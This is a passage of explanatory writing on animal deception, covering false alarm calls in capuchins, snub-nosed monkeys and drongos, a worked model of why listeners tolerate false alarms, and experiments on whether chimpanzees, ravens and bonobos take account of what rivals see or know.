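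Whether the quiet interval deceives listeners depends on how they behave during it, which these studies did not measure. A companion's silence could mislead capuchins only if it made them less likely to go and check on that companion. Researchers could test this by playing loud noise in some trials so that listeners could not hear a call. If silence misleads them, they should check on their companions more often during the noise than in quiet trials without a call.

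## Why do false alarms work, and what makes animals give them?

Keeping quiet about food doesn't help a capuchin that arrives late and finds higher-ranking monkeys already eating. It could still give a false alarm, a predator alarm call made when there is no predator, and take the food the others leave when they run. Wheeler (2009) tested whether wild tufted capuchins do this in Iguazú National Park, Argentina.

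### False alarms at the banana platforms

Tufted capuchins give a call called a "hiccup" when they notice a wild cat or a snake. Wheeler had seen them hiccup far more often during feeding experiments than at other times, with no predator in sight. To find out why, Wheeler hoisted pieces of banana into the trees on wooden platforms a metre square and ran 321 trials with one group of 23 to 28 monkeys. Wheeler varied the number of platforms from one to six and the number of bananas from two to 30. In each trial, one or two observers each followed a single monkey until the food was gone, for a total of 499 observation periods.

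A monkey that hiccups near food may simply have mistaken a rustle for an ocelot. Wheeler therefore counted a bout of hiccups as deceptive only if it met strict criteria:

- The observers saw no cat or snake, and nothing that a monkey could reasonably take for one.
- The caller did not run, make threats or suddenly watch the ground, as a monkey that had noticed danger would.
- No other monkey had given an alarm in the previous minute, since the caller might have been reacting to that.
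- Nobody was attacking the caller. Victims of aggression often hiccup, and the attack often stops when they do, but Wheeler left these cases out to be cautious.
- The caller gave at least two hiccups within three seconds, as capuchins do when they meet a cat or a viper. They also give single hiccups when they are at risk of falling, and others rarely react to those.

The observers recorded 60 rapid bouts of hiccups, but only 25 met all the criteria for a deceptive alarm. Deceptive alarms occurred in 5 per cent of the observation periods. Wheeler had made five predictions about when such calls should occur if they help the caller get food.

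| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Subordinates call more, because dominant monkeys can simply push others aside | Subordinates gave 24 of the 25 alarms |
| Monkeys call more when the food is on few platforms, where dominant monkeys can guard it | Eight callers did so, two did the opposite and one showed no difference |
| Monkeys call more when there is less food | Not supported: eight called more with over ten bananas, and three with ten or fewer |
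| Callers are close enough to the food to take advantage | Callers were within two metres of a platform for 20 of the 25 alarms, though they spent only 43 per cent of their time there |
| Other monkeys flee | At least one neighbour fled after 10 of the 25 alarms |

In seven of those ten cases, the caller probably got more to eat. Four times it climbed onto a platform that others had just left, and three times it stayed and kept eating while others jumped off. In the other three cases, another monkey ignored the alarm and kept the caller out.

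The failed prediction is only weak evidence against Wheeler's explanation. The difference was not statistically significant, and each observation period lasted until the bananas were gone, so a larger supply probably gave the monkeys more time to call. A full platform also offered more food to gain.

### Why do listeners keep responding?

An invented example shows why monkeys may do better to put up with false alarms than to stop listening, even though they lose food when they flee from nothing.

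Suppose that a predator is present on 1 per cent of occasions, and that some monkey always gives the alarm when there is one. A listener that ignores a real predator loses 100 units on average, because it may be killed. A listener that leaves its food needlessly loses 5. If *p* is the chance that there is a predator when a monkey hears an alarm, ignoring the alarm costs 100*p* on average and fleeing costs 5(1 − *p*). Fleeing is the better choice when

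100*p* > 5(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 5/105, or 1 in 21.

The next step is to work out how many false alarms would bring *p* down to that level. If *q* is the proportion of safe occasions on which some monkey gives a false alarm, then

*p* = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99*q*).

The chance that an alarm is real stays above 1 in 21 as long as *q* is below about 20 per cent. At that limit, 10,000 occasions would include 100 real alarms and about 2,000 false ones. Listeners would still have no reason to ignore alarms, even though about 95 per cent of them would be false.

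| Safe occasions with a false alarm | Alarms that are false | Average loss per occasion if the listener always flees | Average loss per occasion if it never does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 83% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 91% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 95% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 97% | 1.49 | 1.00 |

A signal can therefore be worth heeding even when it is usually false, as long as it is true often enough for what is at stake. If both mistakes carried a penalty of 5, a listener should flee only when *p* is above one half, and false alarms could never outnumber real ones for long. With alarm calls, the two mistakes have very unequal consequences, and Wheeler suggests that listeners follow a "better safe than sorry" approach for this reason.

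The table also shows that when false alarms are rare, a monkey that heeds alarms does far better than one that ignores them. This advantage shrinks as false alarms become more common, and at 20 per cent it has almost gone. By then the callers are getting food at the listeners' expense, and the listeners are hardly better off than if nobody ever called.

### Snub-nosed monkeys with mostly false alarms

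In *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2023) studied a free-ranging band in the Qinling Mountains of China that they fed with maize. The band had six or seven family units, each with one adult male and several females. Ten cameras recorded 200 feeding sessions, and the researchers located each caller by comparing when the sound reached each camera.

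The researchers analysed 7,772 alarm calls, known as "chucks". Threats in the surroundings prompted 221 and aggression prompted 142. Another 3,494 came within five seconds of an earlier alarm, so the researchers treated them as responses. They classed the remaining 3,915 as deceptive. Of the deceptive calls and those prompted by threats, about 95 per cent were false. The match with the worked example is a coincidence, since the example uses invented figures, but a rate that high is possible in principle.

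The monkeys gave more of these calls when competition for food was probably stronger. The rate was 1.15 calls per monkey per hour in winter and 0.63 in summer, and was also higher in bad weather and at the start of a feeding session. Females called more than males. The rank of the caller's unit made no significant difference, whereas in capuchins nearly all the callers were subordinates. Wang and colleagues suggest that members of high-ranking units also benefit from false alarms because they can clear the feeding site without a fight. The females' ranks within a unit are unclear, so the study does not show whether callers were subordinate to their own companions.

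These alarms may not have been false at all. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the chuck may be a general alert or a sign of distress in a tense situation. If a monkey chucks because it is agitated, and listeners take the call to mean only that something is happening, it has not misled them about a predator. The researchers did not play recorded calls to the monkeys to find out how they interpret them. The capuchin evidence is stronger on this point, because Wheeler's criteria were stricter and later experiments did include playbacks.

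### Do capuchins discount alarms near food?

False alarms at the platforms worked less than half the time. Wheeler (2010) used the same trials to study the listeners in *Decrease in alarm call response among tufted capuchin monkeys*. Observers noted how the monkey they were following reacted when another gave a rapid bout of hiccups with no visible cause, and they did the same away from concentrated food.

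| Listener's reaction | Away from contested food (44 alarms) | During platform trials (105 alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| Fled | 27.3% | 7.6% |
| Looked around but stayed | 25.0% | 21.9% |
| Did not react | 47.7% | 70.5% |

The monkeys fled much less often near food. This is compatible with callers clearing a place in 40 per cent of cases, because a caller needs only one neighbour to leave, and nearby monkeys are more likely to react than those further off.

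Unexplained alarms were also far more common during the trials. Observers heard 105 in 31 hours, counting only the first in each trial, compared with 44 in 134 hours elsewhere. Up to a third of the trials included an unexplained alarm. In the worked example, listeners should stop fleeing once false alarms occur on more than a fifth of safe occasions. Capuchins may therefore be right to ignore most alarms at the platforms while still heeding many elsewhere.

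The capuchins did not look around more often in response to alarms near food. They mostly did nothing. This is unexpected, because looking around before giving up food takes little effort. If a monkey in the example lost 1 unit by looking and always saw a predator in time, looking at every alarm would lose it only about 0.2 per occasion when false alarms were at the 20 per cent limit, compared with 0.99 for always fleeing. But looking may be less safe than the example assumes, because capuchins at Iguazú usually notice predators on the ground only at very short range.

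Listeners ignore some alarms, perhaps because false hiccups sound slightly different. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, tested this in two ways. They first measured 28 acoustic features of hiccups that monkeys had given to predators (mostly models), during aggression and spontaneously near food. A statistical procedure sorted the calls into these three groups slightly better than chance, but the advantage disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between individual callers.

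The researchers then played recordings of real and false alarms to capuchins that were not competing for food. The monkeys reacted to 10 of 12 real alarms and 11 of 12 false ones. They fled from 7 of the false alarms and 2 of the real ones, though with so few trials this difference could be due to chance. If the capuchins could hear that an alarm was false, they should have reacted less to it.

The playbacks also make it unlikely that listeners distrust certain callers. All the false alarms played were recorded from monkeys that gave them near food, most of them low-ranking, and listeners still took them seriously. The best remaining explanation is the situation in which a call is given, but the evidence is indirect. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt never played alarms near food. Their loudspeaker was also usually 10 to 15 metres from the listener, whereas many of the callers in the earlier observations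 may have been further away.

Being near food could also affect the response in two ways. A monkey might think a predator less likely there, which lowers *p*, or it might think a predator just as likely but have more to lose by leaving. If abandoning a banana platform lost the monkey 25 units in the worked example instead of 5, fleeing would be worthwhile only when the chance of a predator was above 1 in 5. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt would call the response "counterdeception" only if the monkeys interpret the call differently near food. If they are just reluctant to leave, they are protecting themselves against distraction and would ignore an honest alarm too.

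The listeners' positions do not settle this. Monkeys on a platform fled from 2 of 30 alarms, and those just beside a platform fled from 4 of 17, which fits the idea that monkeys with the most to lose are the most reluctant to move. But monkeys more than two metres away, which had no food to give up, fled from only 2 of 54, perhaps because they were too far from the caller to be in danger. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt propose a better test using "barks", which capuchins give to birds of prey and do not seem to use falsely. If monkeys near food also ignore barks, they are probably just unwilling to leave the food.

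### What keeps alarm calls honest enough?

In 1984 Dawkins and Krebs extended their earlier account of signalling as manipulation, describing an arms race in which signallers and listeners each evolve in response to the other. Signals stay honest enough to be heeded because listeners would otherwise stop responding. The worked example gives a figure for the point at which listeners should stop.

The biologist Amotz Zahavi offered another explanation of honesty, arguing that some signals are reliable because they handicap the sender. A male bird in poor condition gains little by growing an enormous tail if he then can't escape from predators, so a large tail is good evidence that its owner is strong. This requires the signal to be harder to sustain, or less worthwhile, for a dishonest signaller than for an honest one.

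Alarm calls do not fit this very well. A hiccup takes as much effort whether or not there is an ocelot, and a false alarm may be safer to give than a real one, because there is no ocelot to hear it. Punishment could make false alarms risky for the caller, but in these studies the only known limit on their success is that listeners often stay where they are. Real alarms probably continue because the caller also benefits from warning its group.

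A capuchin that gives a false alarm may get a whole banana, while any loss of trust is shared with every other monkey that might give one, so we can't expect callers to hold back to preserve that trust. False alarms should therefore become more common until listeners begin to ignore them or callers run out of occasions to benefit from them. The second limit matters in capuchins because a false alarm is useful mainly to a low-ranking monkey that is close to food it cannot otherwise reach.

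Listeners can do better by sorting alarms into more and less reliable kinds. In the example, suppose that half the alarms from one set of callers are real, but only 2 per cent of those from another. A listener that cannot tell the callers apart has to treat all the alarms alike. One that can should flee from the first set's alarms and ignore the second's, because 2 per cent is below the threshold of 1 in 21. The second set then gains nothing from false alarms, while listeners still respond to the first.

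Siberian jays seem to trust some callers more than others. They live in groups that defend territories, and neighbours sometimes intrude and give false warnings to get at food. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, played warning calls to breeding jays and found that they fled sooner and stayed away longer when the caller was a former member of their group than when it was a neighbour or a stranger. Capuchins may discount alarms according to place instead of caller. If they do so mainly at contested food, false alarms there need not weaken their response to alarms elsewhere in the forest.

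### Are the callers just stressed?

All this explains why a false alarm can benefit the caller, but not what makes a capuchin give one. The monkey might want the others to think there is a predator, it might have learned that hiccuping gets it bananas, or it might be anxious. A low-ranking monkey has good reason to be anxious when a dominant monkey is guarding a platform full of food beside it, and captive capuchins under chronic stress hiccup more than others. Anxiety would account for most of the pattern Wheeler found in 2009, since it should affect subordinates most, especially when they are close to food that others can easily guard.

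In *Competition-induced stress does not explain deceptive alarm calling in tufted capuchin monkeys*, Wheeler, Tiddi and Heistermann (2014) looked for a link between false alarms and stress hormones. They alternated ten-day periods with and without banana platforms in two groups at Iguazú, and measured the hormones' breakdown products in the monkeys' faeces. In capuchins these products peak two to four hours after a stressful event, so the researchers could match a sample to a particular feeding trial.

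Stress hormones did not rise along with false alarms, which is evidence against the idea that the hormones drive the calls. All 17 monkeys that gave false alarms during the platform trials gave them at a higher rate then than at other times, but hormone levels were lower during the trials, averaging 627 nanograms per gram compared with 1,173 when there were no platforms. The researchers think hunger raised the levels when there were no bananas, because these hormones release energy when food is short. Within the platform trials, levels were somewhat higher when the food was concentrated, but this increase tended to be strongest in monkeys that never gave false alarms.

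For nine monkeys, the researchers could also compare samples from trials in which the animal gave a false alarm with those from trials in which it did not. Hormone levels were higher after false alarms in six monkeys and lower in three, with no significant difference overall. Nine animals are too few to rule out a small effect, but taken together, the results make it very unlikely that a capuchin needs high levels of these hormones to give a false alarm.

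Stress hormone levels cannot rule out anxiety, because an animal can be anxious without producing more of these hormones. In *Feeling anxious?* (2017), Kean, Tiddi and colleagues measured scratching instead. Anxious monkeys scratch more, and drugs that reduce anxiety also reduce scratching. The researchers watched 13 wild capuchins at Iguazú, eight of which gave false alarms, and ten captive ones in Rome.

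The eight wild callers scratched more during the feeding trials (0.45 bouts a minute) than at other times (0.26). In captivity, monkeys also tended to hiccup more in the ten-minute periods in which they scratched more. But the wild monkeys that never gave false alarms also scratched more during the trials (0.42 bouts a minute) than at other times (0.32). The six animals that called most when food was concentrated tended to scratch less in those trials than when food was spread out.

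Kean and colleagues conclude that anxiety is probably necessary for a false alarm but not sufficient. The evidence that it is not sufficient is good, since anxious monkeys often did not call. But the data don't establish that it is necessary. The wild monkeys were more anxious in the situation where false alarms occur, but most trials had no false alarm, and the researchers did not show that every caller was anxious when it called. As they point out, someone would have to raise or lower the monkeys' anxiety with drugs to establish that it causes the calls.

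### How a monkey could learn to give false alarms

Wheeler and colleagues consider learning the most plausible explanation that involves any thinking by the caller. A young subordinate sits beside a crowded platform, becomes agitated and hiccups. A neighbour jumps off, and the youngster gets a piece of banana. After this has happened a few times, it hiccups more readily beside crowded platforms. It can learn this without knowing that the neighbour thought there was an ocelot, or even that neighbours have thoughts.

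In Wheeler's trials, 7 of 25 false alarms probably brought the caller food. Animals readily learn behaviour that is rewarded only some of the time, so this may be often enough for monkeys to learn to give false alarms. Learning could also explain why monkeys that seem equally anxious differ in how often they call, since false alarms will have brought some of them food more often than others. Anxiety might still be needed for a monkey to be able to call, with experience affecting whether it does.

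Nobody has shown that capuchins can learn to give an alarm call to get food, which is the weak point in the idea that they learn to give false alarms. The rhesus monkeys that learned to coo or grunt for water were using calls that they also give around food, and Wheeler and colleagues doubt whether the result extends to predator alarms. An experimenter could test this by giving a capuchin a banana whenever it made a hiccup call in a quiet setting, and seeing whether it made the call more often.

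If learning explains the false alarms, they are deception at level 1. The caller may well intend to change its neighbours' behaviour by making them move. Wheeler and colleagues think the caller is very unlikely to want them to believe there is a predator, because there is little evidence that capuchins attribute mental states to others. If anxiety directly causes the calls instead, they are functional deception only if selection has favoured anxious hiccuping because it drives competitors away.

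### Drongos that change their calls

A capuchin has only a few alarm calls to choose from, but the fork-tailed drongo, a black bird of southern Africa, can imitate the alarms of other species. In the Kalahari, drongos watch animals such as meerkats and pied babblers, birds that forage in groups. When one of these animals finds something good to eat, a drongo gives a false alarm, the animal drops the food and runs for cover, and the drongo swoops down to take it.

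*Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird* (Flower, Gribble and Ridley, 2014) found that victims respond less to a repeated false alarm but remain fearful if the alarm varies. Drongos take advantage of this by changing their call when they try to rob the same species again. They switch to another alarm when one stops working, according to the University of Cape Town's *Drongo mimics alarm calls to steal food from other species* (2014).

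To test how the drongo's victims respond, the researchers played alarm calls to pied babblers (BlueSci, 2014). The babblers took longer to resume foraging when the drongo's call sounded like a babbler's alarm. They reacted less and less to three alarms in a row of the same type, but not when the third was of a different type.

Babblers cannot ignore drongos altogether, because drongos also warn of real predators. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, a paper that models when animals should heed the alarms of other species, describes babblers as better protected because they respond to drongos, though they have to tolerate the false alarms. In the terms of the worked example, a babbler that repeatedly hears one type of alarm and never sees a predator has reason to lower *p* for that type. It has had no such experience with the next type, so *p* starts high again.

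A drongo would not need to know what its victim believes to change its false alarm when the victim stops falling for it. If it chose its alarms at random from a large repertoire, it would seldom repeat itself and would often seem to have switched at the right moment. It could do better with the rule "if the last call brought food, use it again, and if not, try another", which would only require it to remember its last call and whether it got anything to eat. Flower told National Geographic (2014) that the drongos' tactics might turn out to be apparently complex behaviour produced by simple mechanisms.

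The random chooser is the easier of the two to rule out, since its calls should change as often after a success as after a failure. To separate the learned rule from understanding, researchers would have to look at why a call failed. Suppose a drongo gives a babbler alarm in a strong wind, and the babbler doesn't hear it and goes on eating. A drongo that follows the rule should switch to another alarm, while one that takes account of what the babbler has heard should repeat the same alarm, louder or from closer by.

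## Do any animals deceive by acting on what others see, hear or believe?

A capuchin that gives a false alarm or a gelada that mates quietly may only have learned that doing so works. To show more than that, researchers need evidence that the animal adjusts its behavior to what another perceives or thinks. It might respond to what others see, what they hear or what they believe, and each of these needs its own evidence.

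An animal takes account of perception if it responds to what a rival can see or hear at that moment, as when a chimpanzee takes a banana only while a barrier blocks the rival's view. It takes account of knowledge if it responds to what the rival saw or heard earlier. For example, if the rival watched somebody hide one of two bananas, the chimpanzee goes for the other, even if the rival is now looking away from both. It takes account of false belief if it expects the rival to act on something untrue, for example by searching for a banana where there no longer is one.

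Working out what a rival can see or hear is level 1.5. Level 2 covers both knowledge and belief, but the difference matters for deception. An animal that withholds a signal may only want to keep its rival ignorant, whereas an animal that intends its rival to believe something false needs some idea of false belief.

### Seventy-five anecdotes

Whiten and Byrne suspected that many primatologists had seen deception but never published it, because it should be rare and an observer with only a few stories would be reluctant to publish them. They sent a questionnaire to 115 primatologists, mostly members of the International Primatological Society, asking for examples of behaviour that matched their definition. By 1988 they had 75 records, including doubtful ones.

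Hans Kummer made one of the best observations of apparent deception while watching hamadryas baboons from a cliff. A female spent 20 minutes edging about two metres, without getting up, to a place behind a rock half a metre high. There she groomed a young male, something the unit's leader often did not tolerate. Kummer judged that the leader could see her back and the top of her head, but not her arms or the young male, who was bent over. Whiten and Byrne thought she was doing more than following a rule such as "move until I can't see him", because her posture fitted what the leader could see.

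In another record, a young chacma baboon approached a feeding female and screamed, although she had not threatened him. An adult male ran up, the female retreated and the youngster took her feeding place. The youngster did this three times within minutes. In all the records of this trick, he screamed only when possible helpers were nearby but out of sight, so they could not have seen that he had not been threatened.

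Whiten and Byrne considered most of the records clear cases of deceit, but were unsure in most of them whether the deceiver had any idea of the other animal's mind. They told their critics that they had claimed such understanding in only "a very few cases". They later compiled a larger catalogue, and in *Cognitive Evolution in Primates* they adjusted the number of records for how much scientists had studied each group. Baboons and especially chimpanzees still had disproportionately many records, while lemurs and their relatives had none.

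### What is wrong with anecdotes?

The journal printed replies from other scientists and philosophers alongside the 1988 paper. In one, the psychologist Irwin Bernstein wrote, "The plural of 'anecdote' is not 'data'." He compared the questionnaire to asking people to report dreams about someone who then had an accident. Many people would respond, but nobody would know how many such dreams to expect by chance.

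Whiten and Byrne had seen this problem. One record described a female baboon who groomed a male until he lolled back, then snatched the antelope he was guarding. They suggested that if she groomed him this way during only one minute in a thousand, the chance of her doing so at such a convenient moment was one in a thousand. That calculation works only for a moment picked in advance, and the questionnaire gathered the most striking moments from many years of watching. If baboons had 10,000 chances to snatch food from a male, grooming at that rate would coincide with about ten of them by luck, and observers would remember those ten.

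Some critics questioned particular stories. Dian Fossey had reported a gorilla that built six nests in about 40 minutes, each a little closer to an infant that interested her. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey pointed out that Fossey used to approach gorillas by building fake nests herself, and he wondered whether she had attributed her own trick to the animal. Whiten and Byrne replied that she might have learned it from a gorilla. The philosopher Arthur Danto suggested that the young baboon that escaped a beating by staring across a valley may have heard or smelled something and been mistaken, in which case it was not pretending.

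The sociologist John Baldwin argued that learning by reward and punishment might be enough to explain many of the records. He relied on Morgan's canon, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's principle that researchers shouldn't credit an animal with a higher mental ability if a lower one can explain what it does. The canon is a sensible guard against wishful thinking, but when the evidence fits both explanations, preferring the simpler one doesn't show that it is true.

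In a later passage quoted by Courtland (2015) in *Detecting Animal Deception*, Byrne argued that the records were anecdotal only in the sense that people had collected them while studying something else, and that the observers were experts. This answers the charge of carelessness but not the objection that the apparent deceptions may have happened by chance. Whiten and Byrne thought that anecdotes could be no more than a starting point, and most of the experiments that followed tested something the anecdotes had suggested. Researchers still use the catalogue. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* draws on it to test whether primates that cooperate in more ways also deceive more.

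### Chimpanzees and a selfish trainer

In 1979, Guy Woodruff and David Premack tried to produce deception in the laboratory. They trained four chimpanzees to point to whichever of two containers held food, and then introduced two trainers. If the chimpanzee pointed correctly for the cooperative trainer, it got the food. With the competitive trainer, who wore a mask, it got the food only if it pointed to the empty container.

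Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) report in *Chimpanzees strategically manipulate what others can see* that the chimpanzees guided the cooperative trainer correctly from the beginning, but treated the competitive trainer the same way for the first 24 trials. They needed between 60 and 120 trials to tell the two apart. They gradually gave the competitor fewer clues, and after more than 200 trials two of them pointed to the empty container.

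An animal that understood how to mislead the trainer should not have needed so long. Over 200 trials it could easily learn "if the mask comes in, point to the other one". But the chimpanzees had first spent many trials with a helpful trainer, which may have made it harder to switch. Monkeys took even longer in similar experiments. Capuchins did not reliably treat the two trainers differently before 450 trials. After 400 trials, only one of three squirrel monkeys was withholding information from the competitor, and it was not succeeding with the cooperative trainer.

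### Approaching food by a hidden route

Later experimenters dropped the training and the pointing. In *Chimpanzees deceive a human competitor by hiding* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2006), eight chimpanzees competed with a man for pieces of banana. He sat in a booth with one piece on either side of him. The chimpanzee sat opposite, drinking juice from a tube, and could then walk round to either side and reach in. In a few introductory trials, each chimpanzee learned that the man would pull the food away when the chimpanzee approached.

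The researchers then varied which way he faced and what stood in his line of sight. In three of the six comparisons, he let the chimpanzee have the food if it approached from the side where he was least able to see it. In the other three, he always took the food away, so the chimpanzees could not learn to hide by being rewarded for it.

| What the chimpanzee could choose between | Approaches on the hidden side | Hid on their first approach |
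|---|---|---|
| Food behind the man's back, or in front of him | 81% | 6 of 8 |
| Food his chest was turned to, or food his face was turned to | 67% | 6 of 8 |
| Back or front again, on another day | 79% | 5 of 8 |
| An opaque barrier or a transparent one | 71% | 7 of 8 |
| A side with opaque barriers or an open side | 80% | 6 of 8 |
| A whole opaque barrier or one split in two, with a gap | 77% | 7 of 8 |

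Seven of the eight chimpanzees hid more often than chance across the whole experiment. The exception was an adult male who began each test by hiding but then switched to displaying at the man or begging. The transparent barrier test gave the weakest result, as the group as a whole had no significant preference. Two chimpanzees disliked the opaque barrier so much that they avoided it even when nobody was in the booth. The other six preferred the opaque barrier, but the researchers excluded the two only after seeing the results.

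The split barrier addressed a more specific doubt, that a chimpanzee might follow the rule "go where I can't see his face", which would hide it without any thought about his view. One piece of the split barrier was at eye level, so a chimpanzee could avoid seeing his face on either side. It still preferred the whole barrier, which hid more of its body.

In about 15 per cent of the experimental trials in the first two tests, the chimpanzees first walked one to three metres away from the food and then came back to it out of the man's sight. They never did this in the third test, where the barriers would have hidden them as they set off. Hare and colleagues suggest that the chimpanzees were hiding their attempt to hide. Their route resembles the detour that Overduin-de Vries and colleagues required for level 2 in their macaque study.

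Hare and colleagues' interpretation rests on a small share of the trials, but it is better than the alternative, that the chimpanzees were nervous and backed away before making up their minds. They may have been calmer in the third test, which always came last, but they should have been at least as nervous in the introductory trials, when the man could see them whatever they did. Only one chimpanzee took a detour in those trials, and only once.

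### Leaving food hidden is easier than hiding it

Chimpanzees seem to be worse at concealing an object than at concealing themselves. Karg and colleagues gave 24 chimpanzees in a Ugandan sanctuary a box with four trays, each holding a slice of banana under a cover that was half opaque and half transparent. A chimpanzee could push a tray sideways to hide the banana or bring it into view. For half of the chimpanzees, the experimenter took away any slice she could see, and for the others, she handed such slices over. The chimpanzees had watched her do this in 12 training trials, when they could not reach the trays.

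Before she came to the box, the chimpanzees that expected her to take the food left 73 per cent of the hidden slices covered, compared with 56 per cent for those that expected her to share. But those that expected her to take the food were no more likely to push a visible slice under cover. Once she was at the box, the chimpanzees revealed 48 per cent of the remaining slices if they expected her to take the food and 84 per cent if they expected her to share. They revealed fewer when they expected her to take the food partly by keeping away from the trays.

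These chimpanzees withheld food from view but did not actively hide it. They might have withheld it simply because they associated visible food with losing it, as Karg and colleagues admit, although both groups had received half of the bananas in training. Some chimpanzees may still be capable of active hiding. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* describes a zoo chimpanzee that concealed stones under hay near the visitors' area, so that he could throw them before the crowd backed away. He is only one animal, and he had a long history of throwing stones at visitors.

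### Silent and noisy containers

In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) conceal visual and auditory information from others*, Melis, Call and Tomasello (2006) tested whether chimpanzees conceal sounds as well as sights from a human competitor in a booth. The chimpanzees could approach unseen but had to reach for the food through one of two tunnels. When one tunnel was clear and the other opaque, they preferred the opaque one. In a second experiment, both tunnels were clear and the competitor was looking away, but one tunnel made a loud noise when it opened. The chimpanzees preferred the silent tunnel.

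They may simply have disliked the noise. Laurie Santos and colleagues addressed this possibility in rhesus monkeys on Cayo Santiago, in an experiment also published in 2006. The monkeys could steal food from a silent container or a noisy one. They favoured the silent container when the human was not looking, but not when the human was watching and would have noticed the theft anyway. A monkey that merely disliked noise should have favoured the silent container in both cases.

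This is the best evidence that a monkey can adjust to what others hear, and it makes le Roux's account of the geladas more plausible. But geladas may not use such an ability when they mate, just as macaques hardly used screens to hide their matings.

Chimpanzees did worse when they had to work out what a rival had learned by listening. In 2008 Juliane Bräuer, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello let pairs of chimpanzees compete for food that made a noise as somebody hid it. The subordinate chimpanzees could use the noise to find the food, but their choices did not depend on whether the dominant one had heard it. A chimpanzee may know that a noise brings trouble without realising that the listener learns something from it. A female that keeps quiet while mating may therefore be avoiding attention without trying to keep another chimpanzee ignorant.

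### Could rules about behaviour explain everything?

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argued in 1998 that there was still no convincing evidence of a theory of mind in any non-human primate, because the animals could have produced the results by following rules about what others do. Daniel Povinelli has since generalized this argument, which he calls the Asymmetric Dependency Problem.

A chimpanzee that takes a banana from behind a barrier may have reasoned that its rival can't see the banana and so won't come for it. But the chimpanzee must have noticed the barrier first, and it could then have simply followed the rule "rivals leave food alone when there is something between it and their eyes", which requires no idea of seeing. Because reasoning about what others see always depends on observing something, a researcher can write a rule of this kind that produces the same behaviour in any experiment.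 Povinelli thinks that the present kind of experiment cannot escape this problem.

One reply is that the rules soon become unwieldy. A monkey might recognise five signs that a rival isn't watching: its back is turned, its eyes are closed, its head is in a bush, it is behind a rock, or it is busy grooming. The monkey could then take food, mate, groom a friend or approach an infant. If it has to connect each sign with each action separately, it needs 5 × 4 = 20 rules. If every sign leads to the idea "he can't see me", and that idea leads to every action, it needs only 5 + 4 = 9 connections. Whiten and Byrne made the same point without the arithmetic. They proposed that a monkey represents another's attention if attention is the only thing common to the many different postures and movements it responds to.

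The argument can be tested. If a monkey with the shared idea learns a sixth sign while stealing food, it should use that sign straight away when mating, whereas a monkey with separate rules would have to learn it again. But even a positive result would not prove that the shared idea is about seeing. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that an animal might think of a line of sight in purely physical terms, as a clear straight path, just as a hunting animal can stay downwind of its prey without thinking about what the prey smells.

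Danto objected that economy was irrelevant, because what matters is which account is true. He is right that truth is what matters, but a brain has limited room and an animal has limited time to learn, so an account that needs fewer connections is somewhat more likely to be true.

Flexible behaviour on its own is much weaker evidence. D'Isa and colleagues think the flexible way free-living mice dodge suggests intentional deception, but an animal that has learned several tactics and when to use each will also look flexible.

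### Goggles and peepholes

A better way to answer Heyes and Povinelli is to test an animal in a situation where it could not have learned a rule by watching others. In his comment on the 1988 paper, the psychologist Gordon Gallup suggested letting an animal try on a blindfold and then seeing how it treated a companion wearing one. He also suggested using ear plugs to find out whether a baboon would call louder to somebody who could not hear well, and guessed that it would not.

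Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015), in *The goggles experiment*, tested whether chimpanzees use their own experience to judge what a human can see. The chimpanzees first learned by using two objects that they could see through one but not the other. In the test a human used the objects, which now both looked opaque from where the chimpanzee sat, so it had to rely on its earlier experience to tell whether the human could see. The chimpanzees failed to do this when the test was whether they would follow the human's gaze, but succeeded when they were competing with the human for food.

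Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Cameron Buckner used a similar idea with ravens in 2016. Ravens hide food and steal one another's stores. When another raven could watch through a window, the birds hid their food more quickly and went back to it less often than when a cover blocked the window. The researchers then taught the birds to look through a peephole into the next room. In the test, the windows stayed covered and a loudspeaker played the sounds of a raven next door. If the peephole was open, the birds guarded their food as if another raven were watching. If it was closed, they behaved as if they were alone, despite hearing the same kind of sounds.

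No other raven was present, so the birds could not have been responding to another's gaze. They had learned about the peephole by using it themselves. This excludes most of the rules that critics had proposed, though not every conceivable one. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* makes a general objection that applies here: an animal might work out what it would do in another's place without assuming anything about the other's state of mind. A raven that has found food by using a peephole could expect another raven to do the same without thinking about what that raven sees.

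Even if this objection is correct, the animal can still put itself in a rival's place, which takes more than a list of learned cues and could let it conceal things very well. Ravens and chimpanzees can work out when a rival would find them out, and for the study of deception this matters more than whether they have a concept of seeing. By that standard, there is good evidence that both species take account of what others perceive.

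### Do animals keep track of what others know?

An animal can see when a rival is looking at food, but a rival that saw food being hidden a minute ago may look just like one that did not. *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2001) describes experiments in which a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee competed for food behind barriers. The subordinate always saw where the food went and could see whether the dominant was watching. The subordinate was more likely to approach the food if the dominant had not seen it being hidden.

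To test whether subordinates had just learned to avoid any food that a dominant chimpanzee had looked at, the researchers let one dominant watch the food being hidden, then replaced it with another that had not. The subordinates now went for the food more readily, even though a dominant had looked at it. They seemed to remember which rival had seen what. Povinelli could still propose a rule, such as "a particular chimpanzee will go to places where it was facing food earlier". But that rule requires keeping a record for each individual, so it functions much like an idea of knowledge.

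In a third experiment, the subordinates had to choose between food the dominant had seen someone hide and food it had not seen hidden, and they did not choose consistently. The researchers attributed this to the changed form of the contest. They may be right, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result.

In 2025 Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye reported a cooperative experiment with three bonobos, whose human partner either could or could not see where somebody put a treat. The partner then waited before looking for it. The bonobos pointed to the right cup more often and more quickly when the partner had not seen where the treat went. This agrees with the snake experiments, in which chimpanzees called more when a companion seemed unaware of the danger. In both cases the animals supplied missing information. Animals that can do this may also be able to withhold information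 on purpose, but nobody has shown that they do.

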